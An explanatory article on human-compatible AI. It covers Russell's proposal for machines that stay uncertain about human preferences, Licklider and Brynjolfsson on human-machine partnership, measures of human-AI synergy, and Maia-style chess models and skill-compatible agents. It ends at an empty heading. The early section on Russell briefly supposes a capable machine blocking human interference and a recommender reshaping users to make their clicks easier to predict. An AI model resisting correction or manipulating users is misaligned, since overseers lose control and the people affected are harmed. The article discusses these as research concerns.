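# Human-compatible AI: building systems that work as partners for people

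## What it means for AI to be a useful partner

Human-compatible AI is the research goal of building artificial intelligence that people can understand, direct and work with. Most AI researchers score a system on what it achieves alone, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the number of games it wins. Researchers who want human-compatible AI also score it on what a person achieves with it. A system can score well alone but help a person little. For example, a chess program may find the best move in a position, but a person who copies that move may not know how to continue.

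The goal has two main versions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines that pursue human goals while remaining uncertain what those goals are. A group of chess researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, has a narrower aim, which is to build very strong systems that much weaker players can still follow. Russell worries about a capable machine with the wrong goal, whereas in chess everybody knows the goal and the problem is that the weaker partner cannot follow the stronger one.

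### Machines that are unsure what people want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises how engineers define intelligence. Under the "standard model", which AI shares with economics and control theory, people write down an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. This works in chess, where people can state the objective in full. In the outside world, Russell argues, they will almost always leave something out. A more capable machine then makes matters worse, because it is better at achieving the faulty objective and may block attempts to interfere. He gives the example of software that picks social media posts to maximise clicks. It can do so by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing them until their clicks are easier to predict.

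In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour, including commands, requests and even inaction, keeps learning about them while it runs. It also has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off, since their intervention is evidence about what they want. Researchers study this arrangement with a formal model called the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this approach a "binary" notion of AI and the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed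 objective, a "unary" one. An engineer can check a machine against a fixed objective without mentioning any person, but whether the machine is beneficial also depends on the people it serves.

Russell and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 to work on this programme. CHAI aims to turn all AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". It reasons that people cannot predict the solutions that very capable machines will find, and that some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. Because what is "beneficial" depends on facts about people, CHAI counts the social sciences as part of the work.

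Many researchers now call the same problem alignment, meaning the match between a machine's goals and human ones. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview with Russell from that October, reports that he first used the term in 2014 and regrets it because it misleads people. They take it to mean machines that match human wishes perfectly and know exactly what people want, which he considers unattainable. His own proposal never required that, because the machine stays uncertain about what people want and keeps asking them.

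People make mistakes, which makes it harder to learn their goals from their behaviour. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses a game, and so must have made a losing move somewhere. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. The machine therefore needs a decent model of how people make mistakes before it can work out what they want.

Russell also warns that an AI partner that does everything well could still leave people less able than before. As people let machines take over running their civilisation, at each step they might well choose a machine that is slightly more helpful than is good for them.

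### Machines that a weaker partner can follow

Commentators on professional chess like to point out "engine moves", which only a computer would play. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) note that players often take a program's recommendation and then fail to follow it up. They base a test on this problem, in which a strong program can be interrupted at any moment and a much weaker player takes over its position. The program is skill-compatible if it plays at a high level and the weaker player can still do well from there.

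The test uses an unusual definition of interpretability, a word AI researchers normally use for explaining how a system reaches its outputs. Hamade and colleagues count an action as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can continue well from it. The definition requires no explanation in words. This makes interpretability easy to measure, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the move. A player could continue well from a simple position without understanding why the program headed for it. In most of their experiments, the weaker player is itself a program that imitates human amateurs.

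McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, concede that people will probably stop doing some tasks once machines are better at them, as with solving large systems of equations. They expect people to stay involved in other tasks because the transition is long, because regulations require human oversight of important decisions, or because people enjoy the activity. Enjoyment is the reason in chess, which has more human players than ever even though nobody needs them.

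### An older idea, and an economic case for it

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became a pioneer of computing, had already described such a partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means that two dissimilar organisms live in close association. His example was the fig tree, which depends on an insect for pollination and provides it with food. He wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was, and to do so fast enough for a decision in progress. The computers of 1960 could do neither, because a programmer had to foresee every alternative and the answer might arrive a week later.

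Licklider had rough evidence for the idea. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting other people's measurements to a common scale and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, the answer was obvious in seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, ask the questions, judge the results and handle the very rare cases, while computers did the routine work in between.

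He distinguished this partnership from using a tool such as a mechanical digger, which merely extends a person's arm. He also distinguished it from the large control systems of his day, whose designers had tried to automate everything and left people to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever, because machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, but he claimed there would be a "fairly long interim" first. Working from an Air Force study group's forecast, he estimated that the partnership would be useful for 15 years, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

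Licklider's case rests on what people can still do better, so it weakens as machines improve. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a case that depends less on this. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) criticizes the ambition to imitate people, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether its answers could pass for a human's. He argues that when a machine copies a worker's skills, employers can substitute it for the worker, who then loses bargaining power over wages and in politics. A society could in principle automate everything and share the proceeds, but the recipients would have no leverage if those who controlled the machines later changed their minds. They would be trapped because, without power, they would have no means of getting it back. Technology that lets people do new things keeps them indispensable, which preserves their bargaining power.

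Brynjolfsson adds that imitation is the less valuable goal. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job that existed then, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since lies in goods and services that nobody had then. He thinks people still choose automation too often because the incentives favour it. Researchers like a target they know is achievable, and managers find it simple to replace people with machines one task at a time. The tax code also favours automation, since in 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He wants to remove these incentives to automate without slowing the technology down.

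The argument about bargaining power seems sound, but it is hard to predict which technologies will replace workers and which will help them. Brynjolfsson's example is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour. Airlines could have employed fewer pilots, but cheaper travel raised demand so much that they employed more. The outcome depended on the market at least as much as on the machine, and Brynjolfsson accepts that past patterns guarantee nothing. Some of his evidence is also dated. A 2018 study he cites found that machine learning could not do all the tasks of any of 950 occupations, but it predates today's language models. Imitating people also doesn't always lead to replacing them. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, a chess program that imitates human moves, as a step towards machines that can help and teach people.

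### Measuring what the partnership adds

Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" for a whole way of deploying technology. Experimenters use the word for a number. Write P(H) for how well a person performs alone, P(A) for how well the AI performs alone, and P(H+A) for how well they perform together. Then:

- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Suppose a person answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, an AI system answers 80 per cent, and the two together answer 72 per cent. Augmentation is 72 − 60 = 12 points, the person's improvement from working with the AI. Synergy is 72 − 80 = −8 points, because the pair does worse than the AI alone.

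*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a real experiment with the same pattern. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60 | 80 | 72 | 12 | −8 |
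| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

When the person is better than the AI, as with the birds, both measures give the same number. When the AI is better, synergy is lower than augmentation by the AI's lead over the person. A study can therefore report large augmentation simply because its AI was much stronger than its participants.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives strict definitions of synergy and human augmentation for yes-or-no decisions such as a diagnosis. Synergy requires the final decision to be correct more often than both the AI's judgement and the person's. If it is correct more often than the person's judgement but not the AI's, that counts as human augmentation. Augmentation matters when law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI act alone, because the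 alternative is then the person alone. Otherwise, synergy matters. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, someone who only wants the best result could skip the collaboration and use the person or the AI, whichever does better alone.

Campagner and colleagues attribute synergy to the ability of one party to catch the other's errors. In the worked example, if the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent of cases, and at least one is right in the other 92 per cent. A team that always knew whom to believe would score 92, so a team that scores 72 gets many cases wrong even though one of its members had the right answer.

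Researchers compare experiments that measure different things, such as accuracy and speed, by dividing each difference by the spread of individual scores and correcting for small samples. The result is Hedges' g, and a g of 0.5 means a gain of half a standard deviation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, computed it for 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and found positive augmentation and negative synergy on average. Only 171 of those comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so synergy cannot be determined for the rest. Augmentation and synergy also exclude anything the experimenters did not score, including whether people learned something or lost a skill.

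### Why chess, and how chess programs work

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a setting in which machines outperform the best people, so that the machines' weakness would not limit the study. They also needed detailed records of decisions made by people of every skill level. Chess offers both. Computers had clearly surpassed the best humans by 2005. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the websites store each position, each move and how long the player took to make it. Researchers count these moves in plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

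Every regular player also has a rating. In Elo, the best-known rating system, the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points higher about 91 per cent. Lichess, the free website that supplied the games for much of this research, uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the average rating there was 1525, with about 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000.

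A chess engine is a program that looks for the strongest move. It cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches a tree of possible continuations and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Stockfish and Leela, the two engines that matter most here, do this differently. The version of Stockfish that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used searches the tree systematically and scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, using rules written by human experts. Newer versions use a neural network for the scoring. Leela is an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. For any position, Leela's neural network produces a policy, which gives each legal move a probability as a first guess at what is worth considering, and a value, which estimates how the game will end.

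Leela combines the policy and the value in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The program follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that the policy rates highly or that have turned out well so far. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined, it uses the network's value for that position to update its estimate for every move along the line. It repeats this many times and then usually plays the move it has explored most. The network learns by self-play, in which the program plays games against itself and training adjusts the policy towards the moves the search explored most and the value towards the actual results. A stronger network then produces better games to learn from. The process uses no human games, which may be part of why Leela's play can look so foreign to people.

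Strong engines also let researchers score every move. An engine can estimate the win probability, the chance of winning from a given position, before and after a move. Hamade and colleagues call the drop between the two the win probability loss, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a player's chances fall from 60 per cent to 45 per cent after a move, the loss is 15 points. The best move has a loss of zero. Few other human activities let researchers score each decision this way. A doctor's or a manager's decision may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then luck can obscure how good the decision was.

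An engine's estimate assumes strong play from then on, which limits the score's usefulness for partnership. If a sacrifice wins by force, but only when the player finds six exact moves in a row, the engine will score it as losing no advantage. A beginner who has to take over after the first of those moves will probably lose.

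## Predicting what a person will do

To estimate how that beginner will fare, a program needs a model of the moves beginners play. The best-known model is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced in 2020. Researchers in Toronto have since redesigned it twice. Others have used Maia as a weak teammate for strong engines and in place of the human in simulated human-engine teams, so the results of those experiments depend on how well Maia imitates people.

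### How to build a model of human play

A model of human play takes in a position and the players' ratings. Like Leela's policy, it gives each legal move a probability. Its neural network scores every possible move, legal or not, and the program then discards the illegal ones and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

The network learns from records of human games. For each position, the training procedure looks up the move the person played and adjusts the network to make that move more probable. It does so by minimising the average, over many millions of positions, of

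loss = −log p(move played | position, ratings)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.92 if the network gave the move a probability of 40 per cent, and about 3.0 if it gave 5 per cent. The loss doesn't depend on how good the move is, so a blunder that people often make ends up with a high probability. A model trained this way to do what people did, including their mistakes, is called a behavioural clone.

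Suppose players rated 1500 take a pawn 60 per cent of the time in a certain position and retreat the other 40 per cent. The average loss is lowest when the network gives those probabilities. In practice, most positions occur only once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

Researchers usually grade these models by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. In the example, even a perfect model would score only 60 per cent.

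### Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

Before Maia, the usual way to make a human-like opponent was to limit how far ahead a strong engine could search. Players could beat these opponents but complained that they didn't seem human.

In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish predict human moves. They limited its search to depths from 1 to 15 and compared its moves with those of human players in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, using about 500,000 positions per band. The limited versions matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Every version, including the one that searched least, matched 1900-rated players more often than 1100-rated ones. The strongest version tested was the best predictor of weak players' moves, even though it played far better chess than they did.

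A shallow engine is therefore weak in a different way from a weak person, probably because it thoroughly checks the replies within the few moves it looks ahead, whereas a beginner may overlook an existing attack on a piece.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, using snapshots from earlier in its training as the weaker versions. The best reached 46 per cent. But each version predicted players of all levels about equally well, so none was a model of players at a particular level.

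Maia uses the same type of network as the chess engine Leela but is trained on human games. It consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. Maia predicts the move its network rates most likely, without searching ahead, because even a little search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The highest accuracy was 52.9 per cent, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1900-rated players. Each network was most accurate for players near its training level and less accurate for players rated further above or below it.

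CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, explains that this was surprising because weaker players might have differed from stronger ones only in making more random blunders. No model could then have captured an "1100-rated style", because random blunders can't be predicted. But when people made very bad mistakes, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time. A coach could use such predictions to separate a player's typical mistakes from accidents.

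### From nine networks to one

Nine independent networks can give erratic answers as the rating rises. One may find the right move in a position, the next may blunder, and the one after that may find it again. People rarely improve like that, so the networks are a poor guide for teaching. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The ratings affect which features of the position the network gives weight to.

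Tang and colleagues then checked how often the probability of the best move rose steadily with the player's rating. It did in 1 per cent of positions with the original Maia and 27 per cent with Maia-2. Some of the remaining positions may reflect real differences between levels, so the researchers did not force the network to be consistent.

The gain in accuracy was smaller. Maia-2 averaged 53.3 per cent across three skill groups, almost two points more than any single Maia network. However, someone using the original Maia would pick the network closest to the player's level. Choosing the best tested Maia network for each group gives an average of 52.4 per cent, less than a point below Maia-2.

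*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) treats a chess game like a text, with each move as a word. Its model, Allie, started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and learned to continue games as GPT-2 continues sentences. Allie predicts a person's next move, how long they would think about it, and who will win. It can also resign, because resigning counts as a move.

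Allie can add a small amount of search, and it searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think for longer. This search barely changed how accurately Allie predicted moves, but it helped Allie match its opponents' strength. In 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, the version with this search differed from its opponents' level by 49 Elo points on average.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which represents the game differently from Allie. Both are transformers, networks that split their input into units called tokens and calculate how much each token should influence the others. Allie's tokens are moves, so the network has to reconstruct the board from them. Maia-3 uses the 64 squares as tokens, and each token contains the piece on that square now and in the seven previous positions, along with both players' ratings.

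Distant squares on a chessboard can strongly affect each other, as two opposite corners can when a bishop stands on the diagonal between them. Maia-3 therefore calculates an extra set of weights between squares from the position as a whole, whereas many transformers give more weight to tokens that are close together. The model then scores each combination of starting square and destination, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all, with additional scores for pawn promotions.

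Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had taken from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually starts with three to five minutes on the clock. The set leaves out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest of nine networks) | 92 million in total | no | 51.6% |
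| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

The comparison is not entirely fair. Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower than the blitz games in the test. The original Maia gained about 3 points from information about the previous 12 plies, but Monroe and colleagues list it as using no history. If the test left that information out, 51.6 per cent understates what Maia can do. Still, the smallest version of Maia-3 nearly matches Allie with about one-seventieth of the parameters, so the new representation seems to help.

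Users may also want to describe a player in words. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) keeps a version of Leela's network unchanged and adds a second branch, trained to adjust the network's calculations according to a written prompt. The prompt can specify a playing strength or an opening, among other things. Siu and Istead found a trade-off between control through prompts and accuracy at predicting moves.

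### Why accuracy stays well below 100 per cent

For any given set of inputs, the highest possible accuracy is the average probability of the most popular move. In the earlier example it was 60 per cent, because players with the same rating chose different moves. Nobody can measure this limit directly for chess as a whole, because most positions are never repeated.

Monroe and colleagues divide a model's errors into those that a better model could remove and those caused by inconsistency in human play. They think weaker players' moves are fairly simple to model but erratic, so accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting them takes a more capable model. Making Maia-3 larger helped most with strong players, which fits this explanation. On very strong play, Maia-3 beat the best earlier model that doesn't use search by up to 5 points.

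Some behaviour looks inconsistent because the model lacks information. Tang and colleagues dropped the record of previous moves from Maia-2 because they expected it to matter little. But adding seven previous positions to the smallest version of Maia-3 raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, and the gain was largest for weaker players. Earlier moves may reveal a plan or a weakness that the current position does not.

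The model in *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) also uses the last 20 moves and the time remaining. Adding the moves to a version that had only the position and ratings raised its score by 5.2 points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4. Otter reached 55.2 per cent, but on its own set of rapid games, so its score is not comparable with those in the table above.

To predict the moves of the strongest chess players, a model also needs to account for calculation. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) trained a small network to re-rank Maia-3's 16 most probable moves using Stockfish's evaluations. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The gain was especially large when Maia-3's most probable move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it, which suggests that these players had calculated the consequences.

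Search had made the original Maia worse, but Maia was imitating much weaker players. It is unclear where between the two levels search starts to help. Carlson found little gain for ratings between 2500 and 2800, but supplied engine evaluations in that range only for rapid games, a small part of the data. The data also needed cleaning, because engine accounts and accounts Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up 76 to 98 per cent of the raw samples above 3000.

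Another weakness of move-matching accuracy is that it counts only the model's first choice. A model that assigns a 60 per cent probability to taking the pawn gets the same score as one that assigns 99 per cent, although only the first describes how people behave. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure for this reason.

Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, does reflect the difference. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 had a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the Maia networks tested. For a program that has to stand in for a person, getting the probabilities of the possible moves right matters more than getting only the most likely move right.

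### Models of individual players

A rating doesn't capture a player's favourite openings or habitual mistakes, so Kleinberg and Anderson (2020) built models of individual players in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*. According to Carlson's summary, training Maia further on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but this required at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. The personal models could also identify who had made a given set of moves, so they had captured something specific to the player.

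Few people have played 5,000 recorded games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, a method that needs only about 20. It represents each player by a list of numbers that a shared network takes as input. It first learns these numbers for "prototype" players with many games, then uses the numbers of similar prototypes as the starting point for a player with few games. With 20 games, or about 800 positions, prediction accuracy rose by roughly 1.9 points.

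These gains are useful but small, given that the general models fail to predict more than 40 per cent of moves. Carlson's personal profiles added only 0.2 points for players rated above 3000 when the model already had Stockfish's evaluations. Knowing who is playing evidently leaves a lot unexplained. Some of the remaining error must come from players' own inconsistency, since, as CSSLab notes, the same person might choose a different move if shown the same position twice.

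### Modelling the reasons behind a move

Maia contains no explicit account of why people choose their moves. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues tried to supply one in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (April 2025). They took the principles of opening play from a textbook and wrote a short program for each. One program counts pawn moves, for example, and another tracks control of the centre. A simple statistical model then used the state of these programs to predict whether a player rated 1200 to 1600 would make a particular move.

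After training on 5,000 games, Skidanov and colleagues' model was right about 80 to 84 per cent of the time. They report 47 to 53 per cent for Maia on the same openings, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. Their model classified one move at a time as played or unplayed, using data balanced between the two, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Maia's figures look like its usual accuracy at picking one move from all the legal ones, which is much harder. When Skidanov and colleagues used their model to estimate how likely each move was, they could not match Maia.

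Their approach lets a person see which principles a prediction depends on, but an expert has to write those principles down, and so far they cover only the opening.

Researchers can also look inside a trained network to see how it produces human mistakes. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues did this for Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb* (November 2026). They gathered more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. At the low setting, the network might lose information about the position, or it might keep the information and fail to use it.

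Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across rating settings. So the network still represented threats when set to a beginner's rating, even though the moves it predicted often ignored them.

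Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal values into moves. In new positions at the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent, which shows that the internal values already contained the information needed for the better moves. However, the researchers had to train a separate layer for each feature, and a layer trained for one feature usually did worse than the original on positions involving others, so the experiment didn't make Maia-2 a better player in general.

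A beginner may lose a piece because they never noticed the threat. Maia-2 can predict the same mistake even though it represents the threat internally, so a teacher can't use the model to work out what the beginner knows. Jiao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about simulated students in general. But their evidence covers only features of the current position, and the result might differ for long-term plans.

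### Standing in for people outside chess

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, applied a similar method to psychology experiments. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. The resulting model, Centaur, is unrelated to the human-engine chess teams of that name. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in almost all the experiments. It also predicted choices well when the researchers presented a task with a different story. But like Maia, it learned to match choices, so its accuracy does not show that it makes them the way people do.

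People are inconsistent outside chess as well, and some researchers adjust prediction scores for this. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, describes a study by Park and colleagues, who used interviews and surveys to build language-model versions of 1,052 people. On survey questions not used to build them, the models predicted people's answers 86 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the models would have matched about 69 per cent.

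Predicting people one at a time is also easier than predicting what happens when they interact. Hanna tested this by training a model of each of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, only on games against players outside the group. The models then played one another, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight.

One method of building the models mainly made the mix of wins, draws and losses more realistic, while another improved the choice of openings much more. Using models built with the second method, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of matching the eight models to the eight players, and the correct matching fitted the real openings best. This suggests that what the models learned carried over to new opponents, but only partly. The simulation also left out resignations and agreed draws, and some pairs of players had only 25 real games for comparison.

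Behavioural clones are least trustworthy in situations unlike their training data. When Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on positions from real games, its preferred move was always legal. In games made up of random moves, its preferred move was illegal 3.4 per cent of the time when the king was in check. A strong engine can also lead a game into positions that amateurs rarely reach. A clone's accuracy on ordinary games is then a poor guide to how well it stands in for an amateur, so researchers need to test real people in the same positions.

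## Choosing moves a weaker partner can follow

A program that can predict an amateur's moves can also plan around them. Hamade and colleagues used this idea to build skill-compatible chess programs, with Maia as the weaker partner. They compared these programs with Leela, a strong engine.

### Two games for an expert and a novice

Hamade and colleagues used two versions of chess in which each side is a team of one expert and one novice. In one, called tag team, a fair coin flip before each move determines which teammate plays it. The expert therefore has to choose moves without knowing which of them will play the team's next one.

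In hand and brain, which people also play for fun, both teammates contribute to every move. The expert is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The novice is the hand and picks a move with a piece of that type. The brain cannot tell the hand which knight to move or where to put it.

In the main experiments, both teams had the same kind of novice, but the expert was Leela on one team and a new program on the other. If the new program's team scored more than 50 per cent, the new program was the better partner, even if Leela would beat it one on one.

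Suppose the expert in tag team can choose between two moves, with these chances of winning:

| | If the expert continues | If the novice continues | With a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Move B | 80% | 70% | 75% |

An ordinary engine evaluates a move by what an expert could do next, so it plays A. But if a fair coin decides whether the expert continues, B's chance of winning is 10 percentage points higher. If the expert continues with probability q, A wins 40 + 50q per cent of the time and B wins 70 + 10q per cent. The two are equal at q = 0.75, so A is the better choice only when q is above that.

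In the example, a single toss decides who plays the rest of the game. In the real game, a toss comes before every move, which makes long, exact sequences especially risky. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the team then finds five correct moves in a row. If the expert always finds them and the novice finds each one half the time, the team finds any given move with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It finds all five with probability 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent.

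### Three ways to build a partner

Hamade and colleagues built three types of agent, called tree, expector and attuned, which differ in how they take the novice into account.

The tree agent uses the same kind of search as Leela, but over Maia. At each step down the tree of possible continuations, this kind of search follows the move m with the highest value of

Q(s, m) + c × P(s, m) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, m))

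Here s is the position, m is the move, and Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through m. N(s) counts how often the search has visited s, and N(s, m) counts how often it has tried m there. P is the probability the policy assigns to m, and the constant c sets how much P matters.

In Leela, P is high for moves that look promising to a very strong player, while Maia's policy makes it high for moves that people tend to play. If most of the natural continuations from a sharp position lose, they lower the position's average value, and the agent tends to avoid it. But P's influence fades as the search tries a move more often, so the search gradually shifts towards the best moves and is only a loose model of a weak player.

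The expector agent looks just two plies ahead but calculates the expected result explicitly. In tag team, it picks the move m with the highest value of

E(m) = Σ Pr(x | s, m) × W(x)

The sum covers the positions x that could arise by the end of the look-ahead, and W(x) is a strong engine's estimate of the win probability there. Because of the coin, the probability that a team makes a particular move r is an average over its two members:

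Pr(r) = ½ × p(r | novice) + ½ × p(r | expert)

Maia supplies the novice's probabilities. In hand and brain, the agent cannot choose the move, so it names the piece type t with the highest value of

Σ p(m | s, t) × E(m)

where p(m | s, t) is the probability that the hand plays m after the brain names t. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move that gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, but the hand would find it only 30 per cent of the time and would otherwise play a knight move worth 40 per cent. Naming the knight is then worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 per cent. If the best rook move is worth only 65 per cent, but the hand would find it 80 per cent of the time and otherwise play one worth 50, naming the rook is worth 62 per cent. The agent names the rook, although a perfect hand would do better with the knight.

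The expector allows for human mistakes only within those two plies. After that, W assumes strong play, the same assumption that makes ordinary engines poor partners.

The attuned agent has no separate model of its partner. Hamade and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a network, which means training it further, on games between mixed teams of experts and novices. The results of those games reflect the novices' mistakes, so the network's value for a position moves towards

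V(s) ≈ average result from s when mixed teams play on

The agent then favours moves that have worked for such teams. Nobody has to write down how the partner plays, but the method needs new training games for each kind of partner and each set of rules.

### Weaker alone, better in a team

In tag team, the expector's team scored 66.5 per cent against the team led by Leela. Between two individual players, that score would correspond to a lead of about 120 Elo points. In hand and brain, the tree agent's team scored about 60 per cent, which corresponds to about 70 points.

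All the agents that Hamade and colleagues tested lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. Their moves were worse by the standard of perfect play, but their teams still won the team games more often. This is the main evidence that skill-compatibility is a separate ability from playing strength, and that someone who picks an AI partner by its results alone may pick the wrong one.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

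A team can win because its own novice plays better or because the other team's novice plays worse. To separate the two, it helps to look at the win probability loss of each move. Whatever one team loses, the other gains. If the game starts level at 50 per cent, and a win counts as 100 and a loss as 0, then

final result − 50 = the opponents' total losses − the team's own total losses

This holds only roughly, because an engine's estimates can change from one move to the next even when nobody makes a mistake. It still limits where the advantage can come from. In tag team, the new agent's own moves lose more than Leela's, since it is the weaker player. To win anyway, its team needs smaller losses from its own novice (helping) or larger losses from the opposing novice (tricking).

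Part of the gain came from tricking, in which the agents led the opposing novice into mistakes. The expector's design makes this likely because any two consecutive plies include a move by the other side. The expector therefore gives a high score to positions where the opposing novice will probably make a mistake, even if those positions are no easier for its own partner.

In hand and brain, the best agent made its own partner's moves slightly worse, so its score of about 60 per cent must come mainly from the other team's mistakes. The word "compatible" doesn't describe this result well, because it suggests that the agent makes things easier for its teammate.

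Setting traps is a normal part of chess, and a good player considers what the opponent is likely to miss. Traps can even help the person who falls into them. The University of Toronto's *MSc grad Karim Hamade explores human-AI compatibility through chess* describes a second project of Hamade's, in which an AI coach plays against people in a way that forces them to work on their weaknesses. But someone who wants an assistant for work that has no opponent can benefit only from the AI's skill at helping a partner.

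A cleaner test of whether an agent helps its partner would replace the opposing team with an engine that always plays its best reply. Tricks would not work on the engine, so any advantage would have to come from the novice's own moves. The mixed team would probably lose nearly every game, but researchers could compare the novice's average loss per move after Leela's moves with the average after a skill-compatible agent's moves.

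### Partners the agents were not built for

The tests with Maia favour the new agents, because Maia was both the model of a novice used to build them and the novice they played with. Their predictions about their partner were therefore as good as they could be, but real people are harder to predict.

Hamade and colleagues therefore tried 23 partners that each imitate an individual player. The advantage carried over to most of them, with statistically significant wins in 18 of the 23 cases, but it was much smaller. The median score was 53.3 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 23 Elo points, compared with 120 for the best tag-team result.

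The advantage did not carry over to an equally strong partner with a different style of play. The agents had adapted to the kinds of mistakes that Maia makes, and another player of the same strength makes different ones. An agent can't determine what a partner can follow from an Elo rating alone, because the rating summarises how often a player wins but not the kinds of mistakes they make. The name "skill-compatible" is too broad in this respect, because the agents are compatible with a type of player rather than a level of skill. Agents trained for other cooperative games have similar trouble with unfamiliar partners.

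### Tests with human players

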